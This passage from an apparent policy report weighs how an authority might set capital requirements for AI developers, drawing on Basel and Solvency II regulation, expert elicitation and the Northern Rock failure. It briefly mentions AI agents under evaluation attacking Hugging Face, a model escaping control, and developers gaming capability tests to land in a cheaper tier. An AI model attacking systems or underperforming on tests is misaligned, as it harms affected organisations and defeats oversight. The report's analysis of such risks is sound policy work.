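| If it can, someone misuses it or it escapes control | 2% | 20% |
| If that happens, the damage reaches $2 billion | 3% | 30% |

Multiplying the low values gives an annual probability of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Multiplying the high values gives 3%, or about 1 in 33. Because each step is uncertain by a factor of ten, the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

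That range is right if an expert who is too optimistic about one step is too optimistic about all of them. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel. If each step's range is also 90% likely to contain the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is about 1 in 7,700 to 1 in 140, a factor of 54. The middle estimate is 0.095%. The average is about 0.2%, because the high values raise it more than the low values lower it.

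The next table turns these probabilities into capital. The last column counts only the disaster and leaves out the company's ordinary losses.

| Probability used | Chance per year | Value at risk, 99.9% | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low values | 0.003% | under $40 million | $6 million |
| Middle estimate | 0.095% | under $40 million | $190 million |
| Average, errors unrelated | 0.2% | $2 billion | $400 million |
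| All high values | 3% | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Two analysts who agree on every range could still reach very different requirements under value at risk if one uses the middle estimate and the other uses the average. The average is better because an authority that doesn't know whether the true chance is 1 in 7,700 or 1 in 140 faces the average of the possibilities, and the higher ones affect that average more. The table also treats the $2 billion loss as known. If $2 billion were only the smallest loss the disaster could cause, and larger losses followed a Pareto tail with α of 1.5, value at risk with all the high values would be about $19 billion.

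Testing can narrow the probability range for the first step more easily than for the others. If a test proved that the model could do the damage, the first probability would become 100%, and the probability of the whole sequence would range from 0.06% to 6%. The uncertainty would fall from a factor of 1,000 to 100, but the middle estimate would rise more than sixfold. A developer would therefore have a reason to avoid the test or influence its result.

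### How far to trust the experts

Experts are calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on expert judgment for nuclear safety, developed a method that tests this with questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. It then gives more weight to the experts who did well. Such tests catch serious overconfidence. On a ten-question test, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. The tests are much worse at catching mild overconfidence, since an expert whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time would get nine or more right in 38% of such tests.

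Doing well on ordinary questions is weak evidence that an expert can judge a 1 in 1,000 event, because no expert gets enough feedback on such events. The nine cybersecurity experts were not tested even on ordinary questions. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, which suggests that some experts had a poor sense of their own uncertainty. The researchers also point out that all nine could be far from the truth. An authority could do better by asking its experts about steps that it can check within months, such as how a new model will score or how many customers let agents act without approval.

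Finding experts is also difficult. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop worried that few people know both AI development and the relevant danger, and that questioning them properly is expensive. Many wanted to find out whether language models could replace them, despite the lack of evidence that this works. A capital authority would have a further objection, because the best language models come from the firms whose capital requirements it would set.

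### When the model leaves something out

Fine detail can make an incomplete model look complete. In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how likely each was. People who saw the full tree gave about 8% to "all other problems". Others saw a tree with several major branches missing. They should have given about 47% to that category, but they gave it 14% because they hardly noticed what was absent.

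The nine cyber models have gaps of this kind because they all begin with human attackers. None would have counted the attack on Hugging Face, because no outside criminal was behind it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new AI threats need a different approach.

Adding detail can make an estimate less accurate. If an attack takes five steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. Splitting the same attack into ten steps at 90% each lowers this to 35%. The lower figure is correct only if every step is necessary and experts estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps succeeded. A capable AI agent may find a way around a step that every human attacker has needed. If a model contains 20 pathways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, they add up to 0.02% a year. One missing pathway with a 0.1% annual chance would add five times as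 much as all 20 together, so looking for missing pathways is more useful than refining those 20.

An authority should therefore add an explicit allowance for what the model omits. It could estimate this by checking what share of recent serious incidents fits none of the scenarios. If four out of ten don't fit, the listed scenarios cover only 60% of the frequency, and a total of 0.12% should rise to 0.2%. This estimate is crude, and the missing pathways may be more severe than the listed ones, but leaving out the allowance would treat their risk as zero.

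### Did nuclear insurers price well with little data?

The 1970s produced too little evidence to test whether nuclear insurers priced the risk well with very little data, as supporters of AI insurance sometimes claim. It would be encouraging if they did, because AI insurers are in much the same position. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. One accident in that time is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 per reactor-year. An insurer who had assumed 1 in 400 would look wise afterwards, but even the WASH-1400 estimate falls at the low end of that range.

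The law and their policies also limited what the insurers would pay, so they had less at stake than the public and never had to price the worst accident. Their liability payments for Three Mile Island were only roughly $70 million because the containment held. The separate insurance for the plant paid its limit of $300 million, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

Nuclear insurers' methods may be more useful to an AI authority than their prices. The insurers sent engineers to inspect the plants, and they put much of the liability premium in a reserve that they returned years later if losses stayed low, so an initial overestimate cost the operators less than it seemed to. An AI authority could likewise begin with a cautious capital requirement and release some of the capital as evidence came in. As the next calculation shows, a few years of low losses would justify releasing very little.

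### Combining scenarios with recorded losses

An authority with both scenarios and records can use the records for common losses and the scenarios for rare ones. For the rare ones, it can let experience gradually correct the experts. A standard method, from Bayesian statistics, treats the experts' estimate as if it were a certain amount of past experience. In the example with three steps and unrelated errors, an average of 0.2% with that much uncertainty is worth about 0.3 disasters in 150 years. After t more years with n disasters, the new estimate is

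(0.3 + n) / (150 + t)

Five years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 0.2% to 0.19%, so the developer's clean record has almost no effect. A single disaster in those five years would raise the estimate to 0.84%. Five years without a disaster at each of ten developers would lower it to 0.15%, provided the authority believed their models were alike.

The remaining question is how a scenario changes the total requirement. Take the illustrative developer and add a scenario in which it loses $20 billion. Everything depends on the scenario's yearly chance:

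| Yearly chance of the $20 billion scenario | Value at risk, 99.9% | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Not included | $4.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 0.01% | $5.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 0.05% | $7.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 0.2% | $20 billion | $6.8 billion |

When the scenario's probability is 0.01%, the recorded losses still determine the requirement and the scenario adds little. As the probability approaches 0.1%, the share of outcomes that the 99.9% standard leaves uncovered, value at risk jumps to the size of the scenario. Beyond that point, neither the recorded losses nor the exact probability matters much. Expected shortfall rises more smoothly. It is the safer measure when experts supply the probability, because lowering their estimate from 0.11% to 0.05% cannot cut the requirement by $10 billion.

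The authority must also avoid counting the same loss twice. The tail it fitted to recorded losses already implies a chance of about 0.01% that some loss exceeds $20 billion. If the scenario is just an example of such a loss, adding it inflates the requirement. The scenario belongs in the calculation only if the records could not have reflected it, for instance because it depends on a capability that earlier models lacked.

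Where the choice of scenario determines the capital requirement, the authority could drop the probability and require the developer to hold enough capital to survive a named event, such as a faulty update that hits every customer on the same day. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm requirements for specific unacceptable events. Someone would still have to choose the event and estimate its cost, but exposure and damage are easier to check than a 1 in 1,000 chance. If every developer had to report its estimated loss from the same event, the authority could add up the losses to estimate what one shared fault would cost the whole industry.

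## Choosing between a fixed formula and the developer's own model

Loss records and scenarios both leave a wide range of defensible figures, so somebody has to choose one. The authority can write a standard formula that applies in the same way to every firm, or it can let each developer calculate its own requirement with an internal model that the authority has approved. Bank regulators allowed internal models for operational risk and later decided to withdraw them, while European insurance regulators still allow them.

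### How banks modelled their own operational risk

Basel II offered banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. A bank could hold 15% of its gross income, averaged over three years, or split that income among eight business lines and hold 12% to 18% of each. The most sophisticated option, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank use its own model to estimate its 99.9% value at risk over one year. The bank needed its supervisor's approval to use the model and could not return to a simpler method without permission, so it was not free to drop the model when its capital requirement rose.

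As Peters and colleagues explain, every such model had to draw on four kinds of information:

- the bank's own losses;
- losses at other banks;
- scenarios, in which experts estimate events that the bank may never have suffered;
- business environment and internal control factors, such as staff turnover or overdue audit findings.

Banks mostly used the loss distribution approach, but the rules did not set how much weight each kind of information should get. Suppose a bank's loss records imply €1 billion of capital and its scenarios imply €5 billion. If the bank gives the records a weight of 80% and the scenarios 20%, it needs €1.8 billion. If another bank with the same evidence reverses those weights, it needs €4.2 billion, and a supervisor would struggle to show that either figure was wrong.

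In 2015 the Basel Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, told the trade site Risk.net that most people agreed the AMA "has not worked as intended". Regulators had suggested smaller changes, such as a lower confidence level, according to *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, but in March 2016 the Committee proposed abolishing the approach. The Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the AMA's complexity and the variety of modelling practices, which made results hard to compare and reduced confidence in banks' capital ratios. The Basel Committee (2016) added in its press release that the AMA had left some banks with too little capital.

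Comparability matters because outsiders use capital ratios to judge a firm. If one bank reports half as much operational risk as another, outsiders need to know whether it is safer or just has a more optimistic model. AI developers would be even harder to compare, since they sell different products and test them in different ways.

However, the simple formulas, which nobody had recalibrated since 2004, had also done badly. Peters and colleagues quote the Committee's 2014 admission that capital under the simpler approaches had stayed level or fallen, although operational losses became more frequent and severe during and after the financial crisis. This happened because the formulas were based on gross income. Risk.net's article cites Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which noted that banks' incomes fell in the downturn while their exposure to operational risk often stayed the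 same or grew.

### The 2016 formula and its critics

The Committee proposed to replace all three approaches with one formula. It begins with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size taken from its accounts, which adds up income from interest, services and trading. Multiplying the indicator by set percentages, which rose from 11% to 29% as a bank got bigger, gives the business indicator component, or BIC. The formula then adjusts this for the bank's own losses. For a bank with an indicator above €1 billion, in millions of euros,

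capital = 110 + (BIC − 110) × ln(e − 1 + LC/BIC)

where e is about 2.718 and LC is the loss component. To find LC, a bank takes seven times its average yearly losses over ten years, adds seven times the yearly average from losses above €10 million, and adds five times the yearly average from losses above €100 million. A euro lost in a huge event therefore counts 19 times and a euro lost in a small one seven times. When LC equals BIC, the logarithm is 1 and the bank's capital equals its BIC.

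Peters and colleagues tested this formula on simulated banks. Each bank's business indicator stayed at €2 billion, and its losses came from the same distributions in each of 1,000 years. Roughly ten of its approximately 1,000 losses a year came from a heavy-tailed distribution. Although the underlying risk never changed, capital could more than double from one year to the next. By chance, two banks with identical risks could hold amounts that differed by more than a factor of two.

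Those large swings occurred at the largest of three simulated banks, whose annual losses averaged between €769 million and €1.1 billion, or 38% to 55% of its business indicator. No real bank could sustain such losses for long. The smallest bank's capital hardly changed. The researchers also simulated a more realistic bank with an indicator of €14.7 billion. The formula's long-run result for that bank matched the 99.9% value at risk of €1.87 billion, but in some years its capital still reached about twice the long-run average.

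An internal model can be just as unstable if the firm refits it every year. When the illustrative developer added a $5 billion loss to its records, its requirement jumped from $4.6 billion to almost $13 billion. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) compared the two methods by simulating ten years of losses a hundred times for each of 134 combinations of loss frequency and severity. The formula's results varied considerably more than those of a simple model refitted to the same losses, mainly because banks with similar losses can have very different business indicators.

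The comparison gave the model an advantage, though. The researchers, who worked for the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, drew the losses from a lognormal distribution and then fitted a lognormal distribution to them, whereas a real bank does not know which distribution its losses follow. Mignola and Cope had earlier argued that data problems made the 99.9% standard unattainable, and they could calculate the true figure here only because they had invented the banks.

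The more convincing criticism was that the formula responded little to risk. For two banks of the same size, one with the most dangerous loss profile and one with the least, it gave capital figures that differed by at most 50%, while a value-at-risk model's figures would differ by a factor of more than 30. The formula's implied confidence level ranged from about 99% for some simulated banks to more than 99.9999% for others, so an authority that adopts a formula like this can't honestly describe it as a one-in-a-thousand-year standard.

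Peters and colleagues also argued that a bank whose formula gives no credit for better controls may take more risk to earn back the cost of its capital, and has a reason to hide losses. The formula also leaves out scenarios, so a new danger doesn't increase the capital requirement until it has caused a loss. They wanted to keep internal models but standardise how banks built them, which would have made the results easier to compare. However, standard methods cannot supply the missing data on extreme losses.

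### The final formula and where it applies

The Committee settled on a simpler version in December 2017. Under the Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, a bank's capital is its BIC times an internal loss multiplier, ILM:

capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

The loss component is now 15 times the average yearly losses over ten years. The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the business indicator, 15% of the next €29 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A firm with an indicator of €40 billion therefore has a BIC of €0.12 billion + €4.35 billion + €1.8 billion, or €6.27 billion. Its capital depends on its loss record as follows:

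| Losses over ten years | Yearly average | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €3.4 billion |
| €50 million every year | €50 million | 0.64 | €4.0 billion |
| The same, plus one loss of €5 billion | €550 million | 1.09 | €6.8 billion |
| The same, plus one loss of €50 billion | €5.05 billion | 2.20 | €13.8 billion |

The €5 billion loss is larger than the €4.0 billion in capital the firm held before it. If the firm had no other capital, it would owe about €1 billion more than it owned and would have to raise €7.8 billion to meet the new requirement. The requirement would stay at the higher level until the loss dropped out of the ten-year record, then fall back to €4.0 billion even if the firm were no safer.

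The final formula also dropped the extra weight for large losses. A firm that loses €550 million every year in thousands of small mishaps has the same requirement, €6.8 billion, as the firm with one €5 billion disaster. For an AI authority, this is the formula's worst feature, because only the disaster is an unexpected loss.

National supervisors may set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that past losses don't affect the requirement. The firm would then hold €6.27 billion before and after the disaster, enough to survive the €5 billion loss. Ignoring past losses gives more protection in this case because the firm's record of small losses had cut its requirement by 36%.

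The PRA chose this option for Britain, and ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists its reasons: the formula's capital figure rises more slowly as losses grow, rare disasters are poor predictors of other rare disasters, and a loss from nearly ten years ago counts as much as last year's. However, the Risk Accounting Standards Board (2026) cites a paper by the Federal Reserve economists Curti and Migueis, which found that banks' past losses help predict their future ones even after allowing for differences in their finances. But banks' controls and business change much more slowly than an AI developer's.

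Under the final rule, a bank without five years of good loss data normally has to use the BIC alone, and a bank whose data fall below the standard must hold at least the full BIC. Few AI developers have five years of relevant loss data, so by the Committee's reasoning they should get no discount for a clean record.

The European Union has applied the formula since January 2025, and Britain will do so from January 2027, both with the multiplier at 1, whereas Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses. A bank with a €40 billion indicator and €50 million of losses a year would hold about €6.3 billion under EU rules and €4.0 billion under the full formula. The Committee had abolished internal models to make banks comparable. *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger*, another Risk.net article, describes how its retreat from that goal dismayed some practitioners.

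American regulators have not yet finalised their rules. In March 2026 the three agencies involved proposed removing the advanced approaches and introducing a standardised charge based on a bank's volume of business, according to the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026). For now, the largest banks must calculate their requirements under two frameworks and meet the stricter one. The proposal would lower charges for activities with a history of lower operational risk, such as investment management, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). On 1 December, Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expected a final vote that month.

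### The tests an insurer's model must pass

Solvency II lets an insurer replace all or part of the standard formula with its own model. The directive requires the model to pass six tests:

- Use: the insurer must rely on the model to run its business, not only to calculate capital.
- Statistical quality: the methods and data must be sound and up to date, and the model must cover all material risks.
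- Calibration: the result must protect policyholders as well as 99.5% value at risk over one year would.
- Profit and loss attribution: at least once a year, the insurer must check whether the risks in the model explain its actual profits and losses.
- Validation: the insurer must regularly test the model, including against experience.
- Documentation: the insurer must record how the model works and when it does not work well.

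Regulators have tended to keep internal models where there is enough data to test them. Insurers have good reason to want their own models, since no single formula fits both a firm that insures houses against hurricanes and one that pays pensions well. They also have long records of storms or deaths to start from. Basel ended internal models for operational risk but kept them for some other risks. The 2026 American proposal would still let banks model market risk, with approval and only for trading desks whose models prove robust.

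An AI developer could meet some of the six tests. It could document its model and use it to decide, for example, whether to let agents make payments without approval. It could also check whether the model accounts for refunds, outages and small claims. But it could not show that its data on catastrophic losses were adequate, or that its 99.5% figure was even roughly accurate.

Approval would also be slow. The directive gives supervisors up to six months to decide on a complete application, and an insurer needs fresh approval for major changes to its model. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six. A developer that releases a much more capable system might still be waiting for approval of the risk model it built for the previous one. The authority would need an interim rule, such as requiring the higher of the formula's figure and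 the old risk model's.

### Why ten quiet years prove almost nothing

Suppose a developer's model estimates a 0.1% chance each year that losses will exceed a certain amount, but the true chance is 1%. There is still about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) that losses won't exceed that amount in any of the next ten years. If the model were right, the chance would be about 99%.

A supervisor who initially thought the model equally likely to be right or wrong in this way would, after ten years without a breach, put the chance that it was right at only 52%. Even if the model were wrong, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a breach. A breach within the first ten years would be much stronger evidence and should raise the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the model was wrong to about 91%, but by then the loss would have exceeded the developer's capital.

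Supervisors can test a market risk model daily, and the same tenfold error there would produce about 25 breaches in a year instead of two or three. Basel's rules raise the bank's capital multiplier starting at the fifth breach.

Pooling the records of several developers helps only a little. If ten developers all made the same error and their losses were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them had a breach in ten years. A flaw in a method they all used would make them all wrong at the same time, and a shared disaster could breach all their limits at once.

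An authority can test predictions of smaller losses. It could ask each of ten developers to state a loss that the developer expects to exceed in one quarter out of ten. Over five years that gives 200 quarterly results, and losses should exceed the stated level in about 20 of them if the estimates are right. If the true probability were 20%, this would happen about 40 times, too often to explain by luck. The authority could also compare a developer's forecasts of incidents and usage with what happened. These tests would expose a carelessly built model, but a developer could pass them all and still be badly wrong about the tail index, and therefore about how much capital it needs.

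No number of quiet years would confirm either a standard formula or a developer's internal model at the 99.9% level. The formula's advantage is that anyone with the inputs can reproduce the result and dispute the coefficients in public. Disputes about an internal model concern hundreds of technical choices that outsiders never see, and the developer knows far more about those choices than the supervisor does.

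### Putting a floor under the model's result

Basel's 2017 reforms limit how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its remaining internal models. Under the output floor, risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with models can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each type of risk. The EU is phasing it in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

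For an AI developer with only one kind of requirement, the rule would be

capital = the larger of the model's figure and 72.5% of the formula's figure

If the formula gave €6.27 billion, the floor would be €4.5 billion. A developer whose model gave €2 billion would have to hold €4.5 billion, and one whose model gave €5 billion would hold that amount. The floor therefore limits the damage from an optimistic model, provided the formula is reasonable. It also removes part of the reward for safety, because a developer already at the floor saves no capital by making its systems safer unless the change also lowers the formula's figure.

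A floor is not enough if developers can choose whether to use a model. Two developers might each have a formula figure of €6.27 billion, while honestly built models would give €4 billion for one and €12 billion for the other. The safer developer would apply to use its model and hold the floor amount of €4.5 billion. The riskier one would stay with the formula, so total capital would fall from €12.5 billion to €10.8 billion with no change in the risk. If both had to use their models, the total would be about €16.5 billion.

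The authority could therefore require every developer to build a model without letting the result reduce its capital below the formula's figure. Risk.net's article reports that both the industry and supervisors thought the AMA's data collection and modelling had improved risk management, even if the capital figures were unreliable. The drawback is that a safe developer gets no reduction in capital for safety that only its model can show. If the model's figure is higher than the formula's, the supervisor could require more capital, but a developer that knows this has less reason to search hard for its own worst risks.

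### What could stand for an AI developer's exposure

A formula needs an indicator that rises with the harm a firm could do and that the firm can't easily reduce without becoming safer. According to Peters and colleagues, the Basel Committee chose its indicator partly by estimating operational risk capital for many banks with a simple loss model, then looking for the accounting figures that best explained the results. There are perhaps five to ten frontier developers in the United States and few severe losses, so an AI authority could not repeat that exercise and would have to choose its indicator by reasoning instead.

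Revenue is easy to audit but often doesn't rise and fall with risk. If a developer halves its prices and usage doubles, its revenue stays the same while twice as much can go wrong. Free services and published model weights may bring in no revenue. Basel's business indicator offers a partial remedy. As Mignola and colleagues describe it, its services component uses the larger of income and expenses, and its trading component treats a loss the same as an equal profit. An AI version could use the larger of revenue and spending. A developer that earns €1 billion in revenue and spends €8 billion on computing and staff would then have an indicator of €8 billion, even if its most dangerous model were not yet on sale.

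The authority should not copy Basel's three-year average. Averaging makes a bank's requirement steadier, but it would base a fast-growing developer's requirement on revenue well below its current level. A developer whose revenue grew from €1 billion to €3 billion to €9 billion over three years would have an average of €4.3 billion, less than half its current revenue.

Usage is closer to exposure, because a model can harm people only if somebody runs it. Developers already count tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, because they charge for them. But a thousand tokens of poetry count the same as a thousand tokens of instructions to a bank's payment system. Newer models may also use more or fewer tokens for the same task. The authority would have to decide whether to count internal use, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated,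 not serving customers. Even banks still argue about such definitions. In March 2026 the Basel Committee finished an amendment on how to treat rental income in the business indicator, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026).

Training compute is known before release, but it stays the same whether ten people or a hundred million use the model, and a small model can outperform larger ones on dangerous tasks. Capability tests are a better guide to how severe an incident could be, but they don't show how many systems a model can reach, so neither measure can replace usage.

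Autonomy, meaning what a model may do before a person checks it, affects both how often things go wrong and how far the damage spreads. An authority could weight usage by autonomy. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to usage where the model only answers questions, 10 where a person approves each action, and 50 where the model acts alone. A developer whose usage splits 95%, 4% and 1% among these categories has an average weight of 1.85. A developer with a split of 50%, 30% and 20% has an average of 13.5, so it would need more than seven times as much capital for the same amount of usage.

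The weights here are invented, and a real authority would have little evidence for choosing them. But they let the developer lower its requirement by doing something useful, such as making human approval the default for risky actions. That partly answers Peters and colleagues' complaint that a fixed formula does not reward better risk management. Checking the split would be harder, because customers set many of the permissions and some approve an agent's actions without reading them. A developer that could not show how customers used its model should get the highest weight.

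### Charging by capability tier

The 2026 forum proposal for a capital reserve sorted models into three tiers. The table applies the proposal's illustrative rates to the €40 billion firm, on the assumption that all €40 billion is token revenue, the money the firm earns by charging for use of its models.

| Type of model | Share of token revenue | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80% of outputs formally verified | 1–3% | €0.4–1.2 billion |
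| General, having passed standard tests and outside attempts to break its safeguards | 5–10% | €2–4 billion |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | €8–14 billion or more |

The firm could not cover a €5 billion loss in the middle tier, but in the highest tier it could do so with at least €3 billion left over. Nobody has derived these rates from loss data, so the table doesn't show that €14 billion is enough or that €8 billion is too much. The proposal's important advantage over Basel's loss multiplier is that it raises capital when a model becomes more dangerous, rather than after the model causes a loss.

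The fixed formula's tiers would be hard to apply. A frontier model can pass the standard tests and still act autonomously with reasoning that nobody can verify, so it fits two of the descriptions, and its developer could owe anything from €2 billion to €14 billion. Even if every model clearly fit one tier, moving from the top of the middle tier to the bottom of the highest would raise the requirement from €4 billion to €8 billion. A developer near that boundary would have a strong incentive to get a slightly lower test score. A scale that rose gradually with capability would reduce this incentive.

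The share of verified outputs is a weak measure of tail risk. If a model produces a billion outputs a day and 80% are formally verified, 200 million are not, and any one of those may cause a disaster. Formal verification also shows only that an output meets a written specification, which may not cover the harm. An authority would do better to ask whether the unverified outputs can trigger serious actions.

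A regulator could apply this idea by keeping Basel's structure but replacing the loss multiplier with a capability multiplier. If the multiplier ran from 0.5 for narrow systems through 1 for general ones to 2 for the most capable and autonomous, the €40 billion firm would hold €3.1 billion, €6.3 billion or €12.5 billion in capital. If the exposure indicator already included autonomy, the multiplier should cover only capability, or the firm would have to hold capital twice for the same risk.

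These multipliers, too, would rest on judgment, so the authority should publish its reasons for choosing them and commit to a date for reviewing the multipliers. The old formulas for banks went more than ten years without recalibration. An AI authority would have to review its formula at least once a year, and sooner if a new model could do serious damage that the existing tiers were not designed to cover.

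## Supervising by principles instead of detailed rules

An authority that reviews its formula every year will still meet models that can do damage the formula was not designed to cover. It can instead adopt a principles-based regime, in which it states the result it wants, leaves each developer to choose and justify a method, and then judges the developer's answer. Banks and insurers already work under such a regime alongside their formulas, and much AI regulation has a similar form.

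### One requirement written two ways

The legal scholar Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, illustrates the difference with speed limits. A rule tells a driver not to exceed 30 miles an hour, while a principle tells the driver to keep to a reasonable speed. A matched pair for capital could read:

- Rule: a firm must hold capital equal to 15% of its gross income, averaged over three years.
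- Principle: a firm must maintain adequate financial resources.

The rule is Basel II's simplest formula for operational risk. The principle comes from Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks and insurers until 2013. Anyone with a firm's accounts can check whether it meets the rule, but applying the principle requires somebody to decide which losses that firm should be able to survive.

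*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar pair for AI. The principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and the rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules are more certain and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better. Most regimes mix the two, and the right mix can differ between requirements.

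The wording of a rulebook is also a poor guide to how a regulator behaves. The FSA had eleven principles, but Black notes that they came with several thousand pages of detailed rules. British Columbia's securities regulator never got the principles-based law it wanted, yet it supervised in that style under the old rules.

### How banks and insurers assess themselves

Under Basel II's second pillar, each bank carries out an internal capital adequacy assessment. The bank lists its material risks, including any that the formula for minimum capital leaves out, such as dependence on a few large borrowers. It estimates the capital it needs for each risk and tests its plans against a severe recession. The supervisor then questions the managers, compares the bank with its peers, and can require more capital than the minimum. In the euro area, these add-ons have averaged roughly 2% of risk-weighted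 assets, on top of the 8% minimum.

In its own risk and solvency assessment, a European insurer works out how much capital it needs given its plans and appetite for risk, whether it will keep meeting its legal requirements, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the standard formula. Under the Solvency II directive, this assessment does not itself set the capital requirement. In exceptional cases, the supervisor can impose a capital add-on, for example because the formula fits the insurer badly or the insurer is poorly governed. The supervisor must review the add-on at least once a year and lift it once the insurer has fixed the problem.

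The question about the formula would be the most useful one for an AI authority. A developer learns before the authority does that a new model can do something the formula does not reflect, and the assessment would require the developer to report this before a loss occurs.

American life insurers use a related method, principle-based reserving, which became mandatory for most new life policies in 2020. It sets reserves, the sums an insurer puts aside for claims it expects to pay, rather than risk capital. The older formulas used fixed assumptions about deaths and interest rates, which made reserves too high for some policies and too low for others. An insurer whose policies carry enough risk now makes up to three calculations:

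1. a formula fixed by the regulators;
2. a projection of the policies under one cautious economic scenario, using the insurer's own experience with safety margins;
3. a projection under many random scenarios, averaging the worst 30% of results, which is an expected shortfall at 70%.

The insurer then holds the largest of the three amounts as its reserve. If they come to $80 million, $90 million and $100 million, the reserve is $100 million. The insurer's own models can raise the reserve above the formula amount but cannot lower it below that amount. Its models rest on much better evidence than an AI developer's would, because life insurers can check their assumptions against records of millions of deaths.

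### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank with assets of more than £100 billion. It relied on financial markets for most of its funding, and in August 2007 those markets dried up. On 14 September it announced that the Bank of England would give it an emergency loan. Over the next few days customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* called this the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The report blamed the directors above all, for a "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

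The FSA had paid little attention to Northern Rock. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal audit counted eight supervisory meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. Eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had put the bank under its lightest regime and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The panel did not have to see any financial analysis. Officially, the FSA was monitoring the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, and Black writes that the rest of the organisation assumed it was doing so.

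A higher capital requirement would probably not have saved the bank, because it ran out of funding before it ran out of capital. In June 2007 the FSA approved its credit risk models under Basel II, and in July the bank felt secure enough to raise its interim dividend by 30%. The supervisor needed to ask what the bank would do if nobody lent to it for three months. A developer's assessment should likewise cover how it would pay to close its systems safely if nobody lent to it for that long.

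Critics blamed principles-based regulation itself. Adair Turner, who became FSA chairman in 2008, told Parliament that the FSA had left business decisions to banks' managers and checked whether the banks had proper procedures. He added that politicians had kept pressing for lighter regulation.

Black thinks the FSA may not have been "principles based enough". Firms that sold financial products to the public faced intrusive supervision under a single principle, that they must treat customers fairly. They had to prove they did so at every stage, from product design to after-sales service, and send mystery shoppers to test their own staff. The FSA never extended this approach to the soundness of large banks. Her argument is persuasive, because holding only eight meetings and reviewing a bank without financial analysis are failures to supervise, and more detailed rules wouldn't have added supervisors.

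The FSA's board apparently agreed. In March 2008 it reaffirmed its "more principles-based" philosophy and promised better supervision, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. Parliament's Treasury Committee was more critical, concluding in 2009 that the FSA had lacked the confidence to carry through unpopular decisions when the industry or politicians resisted, as reported in *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*. A weak supervisor has more trouble enforcing principles than rules, because it can't just point to the text of a rule. An AI authority supervising some of the most valuable companies in the world would have the same difficulty.

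### Why the approach depends on trust and skill

Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, lists seven paradoxes of this approach and calls trust the ultimate one. Principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm, but they work only if some trust is already there. A firm that applies a principle can't be sure that the regulator will later agree with its reading. Firms act cautiously and demand detailed rules if the regulator punishes every wrong guess, but some will do as little as they can if it punishes nobody.

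The supervisor wants the developer to describe the worst accident it could cause, but capital add-ons can discourage this. If a developer reports a severe scenario and gets a large add-on, while a rival that reports nothing gets none, the developer will report less next year. The supervisor would have to set a larger add-on for a scenario that its own staff found than for one the developer disclosed. It should still raise capital requirements for disclosed risks, since otherwise the assessment would change nothing.

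The approach also relies on the firm's own compliance staff. Black cites research that found compliance systems were the least developed part of financial firms' internal controls. After the crisis, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 people for influential posts at financial firms and rejected 25 of them.

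There are so few frontier developers that an AI authority could afford a permanent team for each, an advantage over the FSA, which supervised many thousands of firms. It would be harder to find people who can judge a developer's technical evidence, because the developers also want to hire them.

### AI rules that already take this form

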